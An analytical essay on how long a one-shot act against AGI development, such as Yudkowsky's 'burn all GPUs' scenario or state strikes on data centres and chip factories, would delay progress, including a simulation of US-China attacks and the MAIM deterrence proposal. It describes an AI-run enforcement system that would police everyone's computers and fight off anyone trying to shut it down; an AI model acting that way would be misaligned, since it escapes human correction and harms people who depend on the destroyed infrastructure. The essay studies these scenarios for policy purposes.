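# How long a one-time act against AGI development would last, and the enforcement it would need

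## What a single act would have to outlast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds them. Several companies are trying to build both. Some researchers fear that superintelligence would escape human control and cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt, led by the United States and China, that might last for decades.

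A halt of that kind needs the consent of rivals. Another idea is for one actor to stop everyone else without their consent, through a single drastic act such as destroying the world's AI chips. People often call this a "pivotal act", but the forum post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky's term properly means an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later.

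A one-shot intervention is a single act of destruction, sabotage or denial of access, with no follow-up. Standing enforcement is a lasting capacity to detect renewed development and stop it repeatedly. Suppose a navy sinks every fishing boat in a harbour and sails home. Fishing stops until somebody builds new boats. If the navy leaves a patrol behind, fishing stops for as long as the patrol stays. The first result is delay, and the second is denial, which keeps a capability out of reach for as long as the actor wishes. A one-shot intervention can produce denial only if it destroys something that AI developers depend on and nobody can replace.

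### What developers use, and what an act can destroy

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which software feeds the model huge quantities of examples and adjusts the weights after each error. Training a leading model takes specialised chips, electricity, algorithms, data and skilled people.

Of the inputs to AI development, chips are the most exposed to outside control. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the number needed to train a leading model at 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the usual kind of AI chip. Developers house them in data centres that can cover several football fields. In September 2026, the *AI data centers* page of the research group Epoch AI mapped 86 sites that held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*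 (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) graded computing power, data, algorithms and talent on how easily an outsider can detect each input, restrict access to it and measure it, and on how few suppliers it has. Computing power scored high on all four properties, and no other input scored high on any.

The factories are exposed as well. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds and that took decades and billions of dollars to develop. An attacker could strike both the existing chips and the means of replacing them, although Sastry and colleagues warn that some data centres may be underground or inside other industrial buildings.

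The electricity supply is also open to attack. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads. But a power cut leaves the chips intact, so it delays the developer only until someone repairs the line or brings in generators.

Algorithms and data are different because people can easily copy both. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, which Sastry and colleagues cite to show how hard it is to govern a method once others know it. A bomb can destroy one copy of a training method, but the method survives if someone else has the paper or remembers how it works.

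Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. That may be few enough to watch, but it is far too many for one act to remove, and those who remain can teach others. Some of what they know is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and working with others, and which documents don't fully capture. This expertise might therefore decay in a way that published algorithms do not.

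A single act would also have to outlast any models already trained. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and Barnett notes that a handful of GPUs can run a model that took tens of thousands to train. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall weights after publication. Even if a developer has kept a model private, no known method lets one state prove to another that it has deleted every copy, and ordinary training spreads many copies across many chips. An act against chips therefore has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model. Afterwards, an attacker who had wrecked every large data centre would still have to find the small clusters that could run the model.

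### Effective compute

An attack removes hardware and leaves knowledge, so a measure of its effect has to count both. The usual one is effective compute:

E = K × A

K is the physical computation a developer can put into training, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A is algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a given amount of computation yields, and it rises as methods and data improve. Only ratios of A are meaningful, so one can set it to 1 in any year. If a new method halves the computation needed for some level of performance, A doubles, which helps a developer as much as doubling its number of chips would.

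*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives figures that illustrate both factors. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2, released in 2019, with about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, and GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2.1 × 10²⁵, so K grew roughly 10,000-fold. If algorithms improved threefold a year over those four years, A grew about 80-fold. Effective compute then rose some 800,000-fold, not counting improvements developers make to a model after its main training.

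Durability is the time from an intervention until someone can again do what it was meant to prevent. For AGI, that happens when an unsupervised actor's E again reaches the dangerous level. A laboratory under inspection may hold plenty of chips without ending the delay. The dangerous level is unknown, and Barnett argues that there may be no way to recognise it before somebody crosses it.

The arithmetic is still instructive. Suppose that after the attack the best-placed survivor falls short of the dangerous level by a factor R, and that from then on K multiplies by k each year and A by a. The survivor gets there after

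D = log R ÷ (log k + log a) years.

If R = 1,000, nobody adds any chips and algorithms improve threefold a year, D is about 6.3 years. If K also doubles every year, D falls to about 3.9. An attack ten times as destructive, with R = 10,000, would add only about 1.3 years at that faster pace. Because regrowth compounds, D increases with the logarithm of R, so each further factor of ten adds the same amount of time. These growth rates are round numbers chosen for illustration. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has lately grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the estimates of algorithmic progress that Barnett collects range from threefold to 60-fold.

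If the attacker also destroys the factories, K would stay near the floor for years before growing, so steady growth is the wrong assumption. Scher and colleagues suggest that if the world dismantled both its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. This estimate is a judgement, not a model's result. Better algorithms would also reduce the computation needed during that time, by a factor of about 59,000 if they somehow kept improving threefold a year for ten years.

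Algorithms probably would not keep improving at that pace without chips, so K and A are less independent than they appear in the formula. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They changed one component of a small model at a time and measured how much computation each innovation saved. Together, the innovations made training less than 10 times more efficient. They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM, over a range of sizes. The Transformer was about 8 times more efficient at reaching an easy performance target and 29 times more efficient at reaching a harder one, which took more computation. The researchers extrapolated that most of the historical gain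 came from two changes whose benefit grows with scale.

If that holds, a survivor with few chips gets much less out of modern methods than the headline rates imply, and the delay is longer than the simple formula gives. But as the survivor rebuilds K, the missing efficiency returns without new discoveries, because the methods are already known. The experiments used very small models, of at most 29 million weights, so applying the results to leading systems is a long extrapolation.

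### Three routes back

The most obvious way for E to recover is for someone to rebuild K. Factories make new chips, and states or companies bring out chips they had hidden or stockpiled. Better networking methods also help. Barnett expects that developers may learn to spread one training run over many clusters, each too small to attract attention. An actor with few chips can also run them for longer.

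A can rise while K stays low. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of rising efficiency, in which they include cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach, so more actors can afford it. For example, training a program to classify images in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model. After an attack, the performance effect would favour whoever had kept the most chips. The access effect would increase the number of actors to worry about each year, which would make it harder to rely on watching only a few big companies.

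Knowledge can also spread to new people without a new discovery or factory. When an engineer changes employer, a spy copies a file, or a laboratory publishes its method, an actor whose A was far behind can move most of the way to the frontier. AI systems may come to hold some of this knowledge too. Barnett points out that if they can do AI research, restrictions on human researchers will achieve much less.

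Capability can grow through any of the routes, so closing one leaves the others open. Scher and colleagues, who propose restricting both research and chips, argue that a limit on only one would let capability grow through the other. Strikes on data centres and factories temporarily close the route through K. They do little about the other two, except that researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. Barnett likewise rates the spread of untracked hardware as difficult for governments to reverse, and algorithmic progress as almost impossible.

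### How long is long enough

Whether a ten-year delay would be enough depends on what happens during those years. One commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* has in mind a plan to delay AGI by a decade and use that time to solve the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. Rob Bensinger, replying to the same post, agrees that a fixed delay can be enough if there is a second plan that will end the danger within that time. For example, six years suffice if the second plan only needs humanity to survive six more years. Without such a plan, the actor must be able to extend the delay for as long as the work takes. Bensinger prefers acts that allow this, because forecasts that something very novel will be ready within a set number of years so often fail.

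More modest goals need less time. Pilz and colleagues consider the gap between when a leading developer discovers a harmful capability and when malicious actors acquire it. A fixed delay may be enough if governments can use that gap to build a specific defence, such as repairing the software flaws that an AI system has found.

For superintelligence, the purpose is usually larger and nobody knows how long the work will take. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short. They want a halt that can run for decades, partly because leaders can always end it early if the problem proves easy. How long a one-time intervention lasts depends instead on how fast other people rebuild. If the alignment problem is only half solved after nine years, an actor who has kept no means of acting again cannot extend the delay.

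The question is therefore whether one act can last long enough for its purpose and, if it cannot, what the actor would have to remain able to do. At the least, the actor would have to detect a breakout (an attempt, secret or open, to resume the forbidden development) and stop it within the response window, the time between detection and success. Destruction might still have some use. Scher and colleagues concede that their own plan, which leaves existing chips in place, could allow a quick breakout, whereas others would have years to intervene if a country had to start without chips or factories.

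Nine cases bear on these two questions: a thought experiment, a simulation, two proposed agreements, and five episodes from the history of chips and nuclear weapons. In each, someone destroyed, capped or withheld a capability, or worked out what would follow, and we can trace how the capability might return. Nuclear history is a fair guide to how states rebuild plants, hide them and keep expertise, but a poor guide to anything people can copy, because AI is software, advances much faster than nuclear technology, and is largely in the hands of private companies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) found these differences across 43 works that draw on the comparison.

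## Destroying every GPU, once or continuously

The best-known example of a drastic act against AGI development comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. One is that the first group to build AGI will have little time to use it. *AGI Ruin* argues that because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, five other groups will be able to destroy the world two years after the leader can. In Yudkowsky's view, the leader must therefore use its AGI to stop the others. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", using a swarm of microscopic machines to find and destroy the chips.

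Yudkowsky does not recommend destroying every GPU. He uses the example as a deliberate, mild overestimate of how powerful an AI would have to be to stop everyone else, and he thinks machines roaming the open world would be needlessly hard to align. He does not say in the passage whether the machines would burn the chips once or keep burning them.

### Whether a delay counts as a pivotal act

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, a 2015 page on a now-closed online encyclopedia, formally defines the term "pivotal act". Such an act must make a large positive difference a billion years later, and it must also upset the gameboard, meaning it decisively settles a win or drastically raises the chance of one. The page illustrates this with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for bad. Someone deals until an ace comes up. A joker that permanently kept the aces from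 appearing would change the game, and so would a card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90%, but a card that slowed the deal by 1% would not.

Destroying every GPU would slow the deal by far more than 1%, so the metaphor doesn't settle the matter. Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts includes preventing all hostile superintelligences, "in the nice case, only temporarily". Presumably it would be temporary because the operators lift the ban when they are ready, not because their rivals find a way past it.

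Raemon, who helps run the forum LessWrong, complained in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* that people were stretching the term "pivotal act" to cover anything that delays AGI for a few years or decades. Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, replied that a fixed delay needs a second plan. A further reply reported that people who talked about these delays usually had no such plan and had not realized they needed one. Bensinger also said that the examples he had seen from Yudkowsky were the kind that "lets you delay as long as needed". If that includes the GPU example, the burning would have to continue after the first round.

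Another commenter in the thread rejected the idea of looking for one decisive act. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence, and this commenter expected most AI safety to come about in a similar way. Bensinger thought the comparison was too general to tell us much about AGI, which is new and has its own dynamics.

### Evidence for the persistent reading

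One reader of *AGI Ruin* asked why burning all GPUs would prevent AGI instead of merely delaying it. To prevent it, the reader thought, the AI would have to burn the existing GPUs and every later one. It would also have to keep watching for other hardware that could run an AGI and for algorithms that let weaker hardware do so, while defending itself against people who wanted to keep their chips. The reader pointed out that this is harder to do safely than a single burn. Bensinger agreed, and said this was basically what the scenario entailed. Raemon added that the example was obviously meant to include surviving continual counterattacks, but that intelligent people who knew the subject had been surprised to hear it.

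Yudkowsky's reply to another reader fits this interpretation. He describes an intervention on the order of burning all GPUs in clusters larger than four "and preventing any new clusters from being made". The intervention also has to deal with governments, and with interest groups that build new GPU factories or hide their clusters.

In a stricter version from 2021, the machines would melt the GPU farms and stop anyone from building a system with more than one networked GPU, suspending AGI development until somebody unlocked it. In the same discussion, dropping a nuclear weapon on every chip factory did not qualify as pivotal, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories, or better algorithms would have made the old GPU farms sufficient. One participant objected that this depends on how soon AI would become dangerous. If AI would otherwise kill everyone within six months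 to two years, a ten-year delay would multiply the time for alignment research by 5 to 20.

The essay's argument also requires reading the act as continuous destruction, because destroying every GPU once would not stop hardware or software progress. Yudkowsky writes that if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline unless both kinds of progress stopped completely everywhere on Earth.

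### What a single burn would achieve

Suppose the machines burned every GPU once and then fell apart, leaving the chip factories alone. Josh You estimates that sales of AI computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth has been steady, all the computing power ever sold equals roughly 13 months of output at the latest pace, so factories that merely maintained their output would replace the lost stock in that time. Factories that kept growing at the same rate would replace it in about nine months. The data centres and their power connections would also survive. A government that sent all the new chips to one laboratory could resume training before the whole stock was replaced.

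The 2021 discussion was probably right to exclude even the destruction of the factories, but that would at least delay AGI development by years. Yudkowsky worries that somebody else will destroy the world within six months or three years, and destroying the GPUs but not the factories would postpone that by only about a year. One reader remarked that by the time the new GPUs arrived, whoever had burned the old ones would be in prison or dead, and so unable to do it again.

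### Falling back on CPUs

If the destruction continues, developers must use other hardware, most obviously the CPU, the general-purpose processor in every ordinary computer. A GPU does thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits the training of neural networks. A CPU does fewer at a time but handles complicated sequences of instructions better.

The reader who expected the burner to end up in prison also thought that CPUs would eventually be enough. Leading models from less than ten years ago already run on CPUs with little loss of accuracy. The reader cited the lottery-ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large neural network contains much smaller ones that could reach similar accuracy if trained alone. The company Neural Magic had used related methods to prune models until they ran well on CPUs. If developers could train pruned networks from the start, they might not need GPUs at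 all.

Another reader replied that developers generally have to train the large network before they can thin it out, that CPUs are much worse at this training, and that past attempts to train thin networks from the start had not succeeded. The reader also assumed the burning would continue and estimated how long CPUs would need to catch up. The estimate used a GPU advantage of about 20-fold and assumed that the compute needed to train a model to a given standard halves every 16 months. The reader rounded the gap up to five halvings, or "at least half a decade".

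More exactly, a factor of 20 is 4.3 halvings, which take about 5.8 years. If the compute required instead fell to a third each year, the illustrative rate used earlier for algorithmic progress, the gap would close in about 2.7 years.

The 20-fold figure holds up reasonably well. According to the makers' specifications, Nvidia's B200 GPU does about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak, about 9 times as many as Intel's Xeon 6980P, a 128-core server CPU with special circuits for AI arithmetic, which does about 260 trillion at its base speed. CPUs without those circuits are several times slower still, and newer GPUs are faster than the B200. Peak speeds also understate the GPU's advantage, because large training runs depend on fast links between chips and on software that engineers have spent years tuning for GPUs. But a GPU costs more than a CPU, so the gap per dollar is smaller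 than the gap per chip.

The choice of ratio matters less than one might expect, because the time depends on its logarithm:

| GPU advantage over CPUs | Cost halves every 16 months | Cost falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 20-fold | 5.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 100-fold | 8.9 years | 4.2 years |

The reply mistakenly treated the 16-month figure as including better hardware, which lengthened its estimate. The figure comes from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who in 2020 counted the arithmetic operations needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard. That count leaves out hardware improvements, so the 5.8-year estimate assumes that CPUs never improve. If CPUs also delivered 20% more computation per dollar each year, the gap would close in about 4.3 years.

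These are the times CPUs need to match what GPUs could do on the day of the burn, but that much computing power may not be enough for AGI. If developers on that day still needed 100 times more, the total shortfall would be 2,000-fold, and making it up would take about 14.6 years at the slower rate or 6.9 at the faster one. In Yudkowsky's scenario the shortfall would probably be smaller, because somebody has already built an AGI and the rivals are close behind.

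A rich developer could also make up the difference by buying more CPUs instead of waiting. At 20 CPUs per GPU, replacing the 100,000 GPUs of a large training run takes two million CPUs. The world buys more than ten million servers a year, so a determined government could get them. At 500 watts each, they would draw about a gigawatt, and networking two million slow chips to work on one model would be very hard. Such a project would be hard to hide, but a machine that destroys only GPUs would not stop it.

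### Whether progress would continue without GPUs

According to the reply, the real delay would probably be "more like decades" because the 16-month figure included improvements in GPUs, which CPUs would not share. That reason fails, since the figure excludes hardware improvements. But the reply also gave another reason for slow progress, that researchers learn by training models. It treated the falling cost as an experience curve, in which each halving comes from doubling the number of models people have ever trained, however long that takes. If this is exactly right and budgets stay fixed, researchers with hardware 20 times worse could train only a twentieth as many models of a given standard each year, so every halving would take 20 times as long, or about 27 years. Closing the 20-fold gap would then take about 115 years.

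That is surely too long, because governments and companies could raise their budgets, and researchers learn a lot from small experiments and published ideas. If the pace of progress fell only with the square root of available computation, closing the gap would take about 26 years, which is close to the reply's guess. The finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the biggest algorithmic gains appear only at large scale also supports a longer delay. The possible answers therefore range from under three years to more than a century, mostly because it is uncertain how much researchers need large experiments.

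The reply next argued that training a good model must take some minimum number of operations, just as the price of a Ford pickup truck will never fall to a dollar, however many Ford makes. That must be true, but the minimum protects people only if it is higher than what CPUs can supply. Judging by the human brain, it could be low. A common rough estimate is that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which comes to about 10²⁴ over thirty years, or a twentieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred either way, and it ignores whatever evolution contributed before birth. Still, it gives no reason to expect the minimum to stop anyone.

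Another argument in the reply was that probably nobody would keep paying for chip factories, whose cost doubles with each generation, and that engineers may forget how to make things nobody orders. This is more persuasive if the burner destroys all advanced chips. If it spares CPUs, the leading factories would still have customers for phone and server processors, which they make with the same technology as GPUs, and would keep their skilled staff.

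### What counts as a GPU

Machines that destroy chips for decades would need a rule for which ones to destroy. "GPU," taken literally, is already a poor rule because some AI hardware isn't a GPU. Google trains its models on its own AI accelerators, called TPUs, and Intel's Xeon is a CPU with built-in AI circuits. Chip designers would also study which chips the machines destroyed, then build accelerators that resembled the ones left alone.

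A rule based on speed would be harder to evade. One questioner in the 2021 discussion asked whether the plan was to destroy every computer capable of more than 10¹⁵ operations a second, and what would then happen to projects that spread their work over many computers. A single B200 exceeds that limit, so the rule would cover today's best AI chips, but a developer could still connect many slower ones.

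Yudkowsky's rule limits cluster size, which deals with some of this, but the rule stays fixed while algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given result fell threefold a year, four GPUs could do after 9.2 years what 100,000 could do at the time of the burn. If it halved every 16 months, this would take 19.5 years. Both figures ignore the slowdown from lost experiments, and a run on four GPUs might also take too long or need too much memory. Any fixed limit on hardware still becomes less restrictive every year. To keep the same degree of control, the system would have to track improvements in algorithms and lower its limit accordingly.

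Destroying far more hardware could close the loopholes that a narrow rule leaves developers, but it would do much more harm. In a comment on *AGI Ruin*, Vaniver argued that the world could recover from the loss of its GPUs. Hospitals would still have power and transport would probably keep running, because most industries depend on CPUs rather than GPUs, but cryptocurrencies, entertainment and many uses of AI would suffer badly. Another reader estimated that burning all the computing equipment capable of supporting AGI would disrupt the whole economy for years and cause tens of millions of deaths. A rule broad enough to stop developers might therefore be a catastrophe in itself.

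The reader who defended the persistent burn thought the loophole mattered little. Somebody might eventually collect enough CPUs to build an AGI, but it would take a long time, and nobody requires other safety measures to work for a billion years. This argument is reasonable if alignment researchers need ten or twenty years and the burn provides them, but weaker if nobody knows how long they need. The researchers also need computers. A commenter called Daphne_W pointed out that the system would have to stop people from getting round its blacklist to build a dangerous AGI while letting others find a way to build a safe one. A list of forbidden chips isn't enough for this, because somebody has to judge what each project is doing.

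"Burn all GPUs" is therefore best understood as an enforcement system that begins with a single act. The first burn removes the existing stock, but the effect would last almost entirely because the system kept finding new clusters, revising its own rules and fighting off anyone who tried to shut it down. A milder but similar suggestion under *AGI Ruin* was to run thousands of fast computer emulations of the best human thinkers, who would monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. In both cases, one actor would police everyone else's computers, which is close to what Andrew Critch objects to in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* when he warns against getting the whole change from a single agent. Arbital lists a world government with a powerful monitoring regime as only a borderline case of a game-changing event, yet a lasting GPU burner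 would need monitoring on the same scale.

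## A simulation of attacks on AI computing

Nobody has machines that can find and burn every GPU, so a state that attacked a rival's AI industry would have to use ordinary weapons, and some of the rival's chips would survive. In 2026 a researcher published a simulation of such attacks to estimate how long the United States or China could delay the other's progress towards superintelligence by destroying computing hardware. The estimates ranged from roughly one to five years. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, no version of the simulation gave a delay of more than three years.

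The simulation starts from a target level of effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Each target represents a milestone defined by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, such as a superhuman AI researcher or superintelligence. The growth in the world's AI chips comes from a forecast by Romeo Dean, and the division of chips among countries comes from Epoch AI data. The researcher assumed that China has about 14% of the world's AI computing now but would have only 9% by the time of an attack, expecting the United States to have partly closed off imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign chips by then.

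Another model, also from the AI Futures Project, estimates software progress from computing power. Laboratories with more chips can run more experiments, and they can increasingly run AI systems that design and test experiments. To simulate an attack, the researcher removed chips from the forecast, ran it again and measured how much the attack delayed the defender in reaching the target. The runs differed in how much hardware the attacker destroyed, whether chip production also stopped, whether the attacker kept attacking and whether the defender pooled the surviving chips.

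### How fast production makes up a loss

A single attack on existing chips achieved very little in the simulation, even if it destroyed 90% of a country's computing. A toy example, with no software progress in it, shows why. Suppose a country's stock of AI computing doubles every year. An attack destroys 90% of the stock, but the factories go on delivering every chip they had planned to deliver. If the stock was 1 on the day of the attack, the plan was to have 2^t after t years. The country now has

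2^t − 0.9.

The stock returns to 1 when 2^t = 1.9, after 0.93 years. It recovers this quickly because a stock that doubles every year grows as much in one year as in all the years before it.

The simulation instead measures how late the country reaches a level of stock it had planned to reach. Suppose a training run needs twice the old stock, which the country expected to have after one year. With 0.9 of the old stock missing, it has to wait until 2^t = 2.9, or 1.54 years, so the run is 0.54 years late. A run that needs 32 times the old stock, originally due after five years, is only about two weeks late, because the missing amount stays at 0.9 while the stock keeps doubling.

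If the attacker stays and also destroys 90% of all new production, the country's stock is 0.1 × 2^t, which takes 3.3 years to get back to 1. The country reaches every later level 3.3 years late too, because it is following its original path at a tenth of the size. Destroying 99% would make the delay 6.6 years. The stock still doubles every year as long as a fixed share of the chips gets through, so continued destruction delays the buildup but doesn't prevent it. Just to keep the number of new chips constant from year to year, the attacker would have to halve the share that gets through every year.

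An attacker could also stop production. In the table's scenario, the factories deliver nothing for three years, an assumed round number, and then resume where they left off.

| When the country had planned to reach the level | Delay if 90% of chips are lost once | Delay if production stops for three years | Delay from both | Delay if 90% of chips and 90% of new production are lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
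| Day of the attack | 0.93 years | None | 3.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 year later | 0.54 years | 3 years | 3.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 2 years later | 0.29 years | 3 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 5 years later | 0.04 years | 3 years | 3.0 years | 3.3 years |

The simulation shows much the same pattern. The researcher estimated that destroying the few leading chip factories would remove more than 90% of future computing for years. The longest delay from this attack was nearly ten times the longest from destroying existing chips. But stopping production achieves less as the target gets closer, because by then the defender has installed most of the chips it needs. The top row of the table shows the extreme case. Combining the two attacks did not raise the longest delay by much, but it stayed effective for longer, because a defender that has lost its existing chips depends on new ones again.

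In the most severe scenario, the attacker destroyed the factories and 90% of existing computing, then 90% of whatever came online each month. This was much more effective than any single attack. In the toy example, it would cause a 6.3-year delay, with three years from the stoppage and 3.3 from the continued destruction.

At the faster growth rate that Josh You estimates for recent sales, the country recovers from a single 90% loss in 0.70 years and from continued 90% destruction in 2.5 years.

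### Why the delay shrinks in the last year

The three-year ceiling applies to all the scenarios, even the one in which the attacker never stops. This is because, in the software model, AI systems close to superintelligence already do much of the research, and each improvement in them speeds up the next. The researcher concluded that while this feedback (often called an intelligence explosion) continues, algorithms improve too fast for anyone to prevent superintelligence indefinitely by destroying chips.

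A rough calculation gives delays of a similar size. Suppose a laboratory is one year of research away from superintelligence, and its research speed is proportional to the square root of its computing power. If an attacker limits it to a tenth of its chips, research runs at 32% of its former speed and the remaining work takes 3.2 years, a delay of 2.2 years. If the attacker limits it to a hundredth, the work takes ten years, a delay of nine. Removing the first 90% of the chips therefore adds 2.2 years, and removing the next 9% adds nearly seven more. The researcher likewise found that removing chips has more effect the closer the attacker gets to removing all of them.

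The square-root relationship between computing power and research speed is a guess, and the estimated delay depends heavily on it. A laboratory with a tenth of its chips would be nine years late if research speed were proportional to computing power, but only about nine months late if it varied with the fourth root. The simulation also treats improvements in algorithms as equally useful at every scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that they are not, the real delays would be longer.

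An attack causes the longest delay when AI is still immature and most of the chips do not yet exist. The researcher doubts that a government would attack that early, because that is when there is the least evidence that AI is dangerous enough to justify attacking another great power. By the time the evidence is convincing, the defender may already have the hardware it needs.

### Pooling the surviving chips

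Before an attack, many companies share a country's chips and use a large part of them to serve customers. Afterwards, the government could seize the chips and give them to one laboratory. The researcher modelled this by giving the leading laboratory 90% of the surviving computing power, and of all that was built later, to use only for research. In the simulation, this reallocation nearly cancelled the delay from the combined attack on chips and production.

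The simulation initially assumes that the leading laboratory holds 20% of the country's computing and uses 37% of that share to serve customers, which leaves 12.6% of the national total for research. If the country lost 90% of its computing and the laboratory's research received nine-tenths of what remained, research would have 9% of the old total, a loss of less than a third. A laboratory that began with under 14% of the national total would end up with more computing for research than before.

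If the attack stops chip production but leaves existing chips intact, pooling gives the same laboratory about seven times its former research computing. Some of the milder attacks in the simulation therefore brought superintelligence closer. For example, the researcher says a Chinese blockade of Taiwan might frighten the US government into pooling its chips, leaving the leading American laboratory better equipped than it would have been without the blockade.

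These results depend partly on what the government would have done without an attack. If it was about to pool its chips anyway, pooling them afterward does not offset any of the attack's effect. Pooling also works only once, because the government would have few other chips left to requisition if the attacker returned. It therefore offsets more of the effect of a single attack than of a continuing campaign, although a country that has just lost 90% of its computing seems likely to disperse and protect whatever it builds next.

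### Whether anyone would pay to rebuild

The simulation assumes that the defender keeps to its construction schedule whatever the cost. The researcher admits that private investors and insurers would be reluctant to risk billions of dollars on buildings an enemy had just shown it could destroy, but thinks a government might pay instead, since infrastructure that an enemy chooses to attack is probably worth funding.

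Investors already have some reason to worry. Iran's retaliation in the 2026 war hit commercial data centres in the Gulf, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) warned that trillions of dollars of investment carry growing security risks. Those strikes were far smaller than any in the simulation, so they are a poor guide to how investors would react to the loss of most of a country's AI industry.

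The assumption can greatly affect the delay. In the toy example, if construction continues at its existing pace after the attack but stops growing, the country regains its old stock in 1.3 years, not much later than if construction had kept growing. But it takes 11.4 years to reach eight times the old stock, the level it had planned to reach in three. Nearly all of that delay comes from the end of growth, since reaching that level would have taken 10.1 years if investors had stopped expanding construction without any attack.

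The effects of an attack could therefore last much longer than in the simulation if it ended the investment boom. That would depend on the decisions of banks and governments, which the attacker cannot control. Fear of a rival might equally lead the defender to spend more than it had planned.

### How long surviving chips stay useful

If chip production stops for years, the defender has to rely on old chips, so it matters how soon they wear out. Companies commonly assume in their accounts that chips have a useful life of five or six years. Mihir Kshirsagar argues in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* that a chip is competitive at the frontier for only one or two years. An investment manager quoted by Tully (2026) in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race* considers some of the hardware worthless in as little as three years. Experts interviewed for CNN's *The big wrinkle in the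 multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) expected chips to be used in training for 18 months to three years, then for lighter work for several years.

These estimates mostly describe how long a chip is worth running when better ones keep arriving. Kshirsagar points out that the price of renting Nvidia's H100 chip fell from over $8 an hour to around $2.50, and that the newer Blackwell chips are roughly 25 times as efficient by one index. An owner with a limited electricity supply is better off replacing old chips even if they still work. After an attack on the factories, there would be nothing to replace them with. Old chips would become more valuable, and their owners would presumably run them until they broke.

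Physical wear is slower. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) reports that the data scientist David Bader estimates about 9% of GPUs fail each year, and that the economist Tim DeStefano estimates AI chips may physically last five to ten years. If 9% of the remaining chips failed each year and nobody repaired any, 62% would still work after five years and 39% after ten.

Chips may last even longer than that. Sean Goedecke has collected anecdotes suggesting so. Google has said that some of its eight-year-old AI chips were running at full utilisation, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said the company had never retired a server using the A100, an Nvidia chip made from 2020 to 2024. Someone running a university cluster reported losing less than 20% of its GPUs in six years. But companies have an interest in making their hardware sound durable, and Goedecke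 notes that hard data are scarce because modern AI data centres are so new.

Better software can also make old chips faster. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) say it can make the five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first. If so, a stock of A100s that lost 9% of its chips every year could still do 25% to 87% more work after five years than when it was installed. The gains might be smaller after an attack, because engineers write some of this software for newer chips and then adapt it to older ones.

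Chip wear does little to prolong the delay. If 9% of the chips fail each year and nobody makes new ones, effective compute still rises as long as software gets about 10% more efficient annually. Software has recently improved much faster than that, so research would have to slow enormously before chip failures outweighed its gains.

### Threatening an attack instead of carrying it out

The researcher built the simulation to test Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They expect that a state would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival acquire superintelligence alone and dominate everyone else. If both sides know this, each has a reason to hold back. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation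 after an attack, while under MAIM the sabotage comes before the project succeeds.

A state can repeat a threat of sabotage every year, so the threat can last longer than the damage from any one attack. But the threat is weaker if the project would soon recover, as David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Developers could restart a damaged training run from the last good copy, and Abecassis had yet to see sabotage stop AI development in a war game. Both sides usually attacked each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. Abecassis doubts that a delay would deter a government that expects either to win world dominance or to lose its independence. A rival would probably have to threaten things unrelated to AI, which would carry a greater risk of war.

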